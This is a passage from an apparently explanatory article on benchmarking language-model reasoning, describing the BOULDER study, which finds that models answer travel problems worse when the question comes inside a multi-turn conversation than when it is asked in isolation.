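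*ToolTurns* uses a checker to flag such messages. Researchers can also avoid simulated users by writing the conversation in advance and testing only the model's last reply. This gives every model the same conversation, but the model didn't write the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether its own would have led the conversation astray.

### The same problem inside a conversation

Kartáč and colleagues used conversations written in advance to measure the effect of dialogue. Their benchmark, BOULDER, has eight kinds of travel problem, such as working out the price of a group's tickets, finding which restaurants are open for a whole afternoon, or choosing the last train that arrives before sunset. Each problem comes in two versions. In one, the model gets the data and a question. In the other, it acts as a travel assistant and gets the same question at the end of a conversation in which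 the assistant has already looked up the same data.

The replies are free-form, but each problem has a definite answer, so no model has to judge whether a reply is good. A second model extracts the answer from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct one. When the researchers checked 5,760 extractions by hand, between 95% and 99% were right, depending on the kind of problem. The program can also generate new problems at any time, so models can't have memorised the answers.

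All this makes the comparison unusually clean. The eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, did consistently and substantially worse in conversation. In one example, the assistant recommended the right train when given the isolated version, but in the conversation it got the time of sunset wrong and recommended a train that arrived even later than its mistaken sunset time. In further experiments, most of the gap came from the conversation having several turns, with smaller effects from playing the role of an assistant and having to use tools.

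This is good evidence that scores on isolated questions can overstate how well a model reasons in conversation. Neither version has answer options, so the result isn't evidence against multiple choice. The problems also test common sense only partly, since several are mainly arithmetic or route planning. The user always ends with an explicit question, so the model never has to notice a problem unprompted.

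The same design could test common sense more directly. One version would state Ana's peanut allergy and ask which of several dishes would be safe for her. The other would mention the allergy early in a long conversation and end with Ravi asking for a menu, without referring to it again. A program could check both replies for peanuts, and the difference between the scores would show how often a model that picks safe dishes when asked about the allergy fails to account for it when nobody brings it up.
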